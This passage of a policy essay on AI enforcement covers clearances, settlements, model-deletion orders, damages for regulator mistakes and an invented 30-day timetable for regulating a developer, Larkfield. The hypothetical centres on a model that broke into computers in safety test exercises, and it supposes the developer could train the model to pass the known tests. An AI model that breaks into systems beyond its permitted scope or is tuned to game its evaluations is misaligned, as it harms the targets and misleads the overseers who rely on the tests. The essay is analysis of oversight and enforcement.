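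In AI cases, a lawyer often lacks the technical expertise to spot a mistake. Larkfield's lawyer could read a secret log without noticing that the exercise had supplied the "stolen" password. A cleared outside engineer might notice, but wouldn't know the model as well as the people who built it. Clearances can take months, so the government would need a pool of cleared lawyers and engineers before an emergency, and would have to help small companies pay for their services. For trade secrets, EU law already gives named outside advisers access to the file.

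### Settling without an admission

Binding commitments can reduce missed violations, because a developer that doesn't have to admit a breach first may fix a danger in weeks. The dating site OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026 after giving users' photos to an AI company. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), OkCupid and its parent company admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on misrepresenting how they collect and share data.

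Innocent developers have reasons to settle too. Suppose Larkfield has complied, but has a 20% chance of losing the case and paying a €15 million fine, and would spend €2 million on lawyers whether it wins or loses. Fighting would cost it €5 million on average, so it would save money by accepting any commitments that cost less. A settlement is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel add that most FTC cases settle, and that the agency can often obtain measures in a settlement that a court might not order.

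In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of offering a service that could produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering AI-generated reviews. The FTC cancelled the ban a year later. The commissioners concluded in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the facts in the agency's own complaint didn't support a violation. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint never alleged that anyone had published them.

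No new facts had emerged about Rytr. The political majority on the commission had changed, a White House plan had required the agency to review orders that burdened AI, and the new chairman had voted against the original order. One can therefore see the case as a corrected mistake or as a change of policy. Either way, Rytr had accepted a restriction on its business before any court examined the theory behind it. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the FTC rarely reopens an order like this unless the company asks, so Rytr was also lucky.

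A regulator could make such mistakes rarer by having someone outside the investigation check, before a settlement takes effect, that the alleged facts would be a breach if true. Commitments should also expire unless the regulator can show they are still useful.

### Why deletion is different

Rytr could bring its review service back once the ban ended. It would have been much worse off if the FTC had made it delete its model, as the agency has done in other cases.

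The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data. The order covered the data and any algorithms derived from it. Lee counts at least nine more settlements with similar terms. Those settlements include ones with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that trained facial recognition on users' pictures, and the company formerly called Weight Watchers, whose app had collected data from children without their parents' proper consent.

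The argument for deletion is that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data "or any algorithm developed using it", as FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of what it gained from them. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* makes the same point.

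Lee objects that deletion often hurts the wrong people. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down, so the FTC's deletion order had little effect on it. But deleting a model can hurt other companies that have built products on it. The Rite Aid settlement went further and required the company to tell anyone who had received its customers' images to delete models built from them, even if they had done nothing wrong.

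Deletion also makes a mistake almost impossible to correct. Larkfield could train a replacement, but that might take months and millions of euros, and the new model wouldn't behave exactly like the old one, so hospitals would have to repeat their tests. Deletion destroys evidence too, because nobody could rerun the nine exercises on the original model if Larkfield later argued on appeal that they were badly built.

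In most cases a regulator can avoid this by ordering Larkfield to stop using the model and deposit an encrypted copy with a court or another independent body. Two organisations could each hold half of the key, so that neither could use the model alone. Storing the copy costs very little compared with training a model. The main risk is theft, which would be serious if the model was good at hacking. Sealed copies are also less suitable in privacy cases, because people whose photos a company took illegally may reasonably object to anyone keeping a copy. Even so, it would usually be better to wait until the appeals end before ordering the company to destroy the last copy.

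The FTC now seems less inclined to require deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that commissioner Mark Meador called it one of the "more extreme measures", though he said all options were still available. The agency didn't require deletion in its OkCupid settlement or in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data.

The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern false advertising. In August, the agency finalised orders that make Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). The firms had advertised an AI service that they said targeted ads using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the agency, the service didn't listen to anyone and merely resold email lists (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). Payments and bans on false claims are much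 easier to reverse than deletion, but they do little about a model that is itself dangerous.

Companies also delete models without an order. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted 3 million photos it had received from OkCupid and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of anything. A company under suspicion could delete a model to get rid of evidence, so a regulator's first order should require the developer to keep a copy of the model.

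### Who should pay for a mistake?

A developer that gets its model back may still have lost most of its customers. In the EU, it can claim damages if an institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the developer, and the breach directly caused a real loss. Having the decision annulled in court isn't enough.

Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, found out how hard it is to undo a regulator's mistake. In 2001 the European Commission blocked its takeover of a rival, Legrand, after Schneider had already bought almost all the shares. An EU court annulled the decision the next year, partly because the Commission hadn't stated one of its objections clearly enough for Schneider to answer it properly. Schneider sold Legrand anyway and claimed about €1.7 billion in damages.

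In 2009 the Court of Justice agreed that the breach was serious enough for damages. But it held that the Commission hadn't directly caused the loss on the sale, because Schneider could have waited instead of completing it. Schneider recovered only €50,000, for part of the cost of the renewed merger proceedings. If Larkfield sold itself to a rival in the second week of a suspension, the Commission could similarly argue that the sale was Larkfield's own choice.

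Companies do better when they only want their money back. After EU judges cut a fine on Deutsche Telekom by about €12 million, the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that the Commission also owed the company about €1.8 million in interest.

American claims usually fail even earlier. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration warned people about tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak that investigators later linked to peppers. Seaside Farm, a tomato grower in South Carolina, sued for about $15 million. It lost in 2016 because the law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. That law also excludes damage from quarantines. The main law for challenging federal agencies lets courts cancel a decision but doesn't provide for damages. A small company that wins can sometimes recover its legal fees if the government's position wasn't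 "substantially justified".

The Seaside court worried that damages would discourage officials from warning the public promptly. The threshold formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, a mistaken withdrawal cost €200 million and a missed violation €1,800 million, so the threshold for ordering a withdrawal was a 10% probability of a breach. If the regulator had to pay the whole €200 million from its own budget but bore only a tenth of the public's loss from a missed violation, its threshold would rise to about 53%.

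If nobody compensates the developer, the regulator has the opposite temptation, because it can impose the €200 million loss at no cost to itself. A reasonable compromise would be a central public fund that covers part of an innocent developer's losses, whether or not officials were at fault. The payments wouldn't come from the regulator's budget, but each would be public, so officials would have to explain a series of mistakes. The fund should pay less to a developer that hid evidence or kept poor records, since otherwise developers would have less reason to help resolve a suspicion. The fund would still be risky, because a government might respond to large payments by cutting the regulator's powers.

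### Does every safeguard help the guilty?

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that they give a guilty developer time. Two days to reply, three days for a panel and a week for a cleared lawyer add up to twelve days. In that time Larkfield could destroy records, train the model to pass the known tests or keep earning money from it, while its users remained in danger. The safeguards together could make quick enforcement impossible, even if each is reasonable on its own.

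The regulator can restrict the model while the safeguards operate. It can order Larkfield to preserve its records within an hour, on very little evidence, because that order does almost no harm to an innocent company. It can block one feature on somewhat better evidence, and suspend the whole model for longer only if the evidence gets stronger. The panel and the lawyers can then work at the same time.

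This reply is weaker against a developer that hides evidence well, because that developer will face only mild measures for the longest time. It also fails if a model could do irreversible harm within hours. The regulator may then have to suspend the whole model first, and protect Larkfield with a short expiry date on the suspension and a prompt hearing afterwards.

### An illustration: thirty days with Larkfield

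The timetable below is an invented example and isn't taken from any existing law. It covers only the suspicion that Larkfield released a model without adequate protection against break-ins. At the start, the regulator has the nine logged break-ins and the engineer's letter.

| Day | Evidence needed | Measure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logs of at least one apparent break-in | Order Larkfield to preserve its records and a copy of the model; request documents within five days |
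| 1 | A second official's confirmation that the logs appear genuine | Send Larkfield the logs and allow 48 hours for a reply |
| 3 | Break-ins that Larkfield's reply doesn't explain | Block the feature that runs programs until day 17; begin repeating all 500 exercises |
| 6 | The independent panel's finding that the exercises were fair | Keep the block; otherwise lift it |
| Any day | An attack on a real target, or proof that the block doesn't work | Suspend the whole model for up to seven days, with panel review within 72 hours |
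| 17 | New break-ins in the repeated exercises | Renew the block once, until day 30; otherwise it expires |
| 30 | A judge's finding, after hearing both sides, that a serious danger remains | A longer restriction with a new end date; otherwise everything but the duty to preserve evidence ends |

Suppose Larkfield replies on day 3 that in six of the nine exercises, the instructions seemed to allow the model to attack any computer it found. The regulator accepts this, which leaves three unexplained break-ins in 500 runs, or 0.6%. The regulator blocks the feature, and on day 6 the panel agrees that those three exercises were fair. If the true rate is 0.6%, the repeated exercises have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more break-in by day 17.

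They produce two, so the regulator renews the block. Larkfield installs a new filter on day 18, and the regulator runs about 430 more exercises before day 30, all of them clean. A clean result would happen about 8% of the time even if the filter did nothing, so it is good evidence that the filter works but not proof. The regulator lets the block expire and asks Larkfield to report any further break-ins.

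The regulator doesn't fine Larkfield on day 30, because the tests have shown only that the model had a flaw, not that two weeks of safety testing were inadequate or that the managers were negligent. To establish either, the regulator has to read the testing records and question the managers and the former engineer. It can take months to do this because the feature is already safer.
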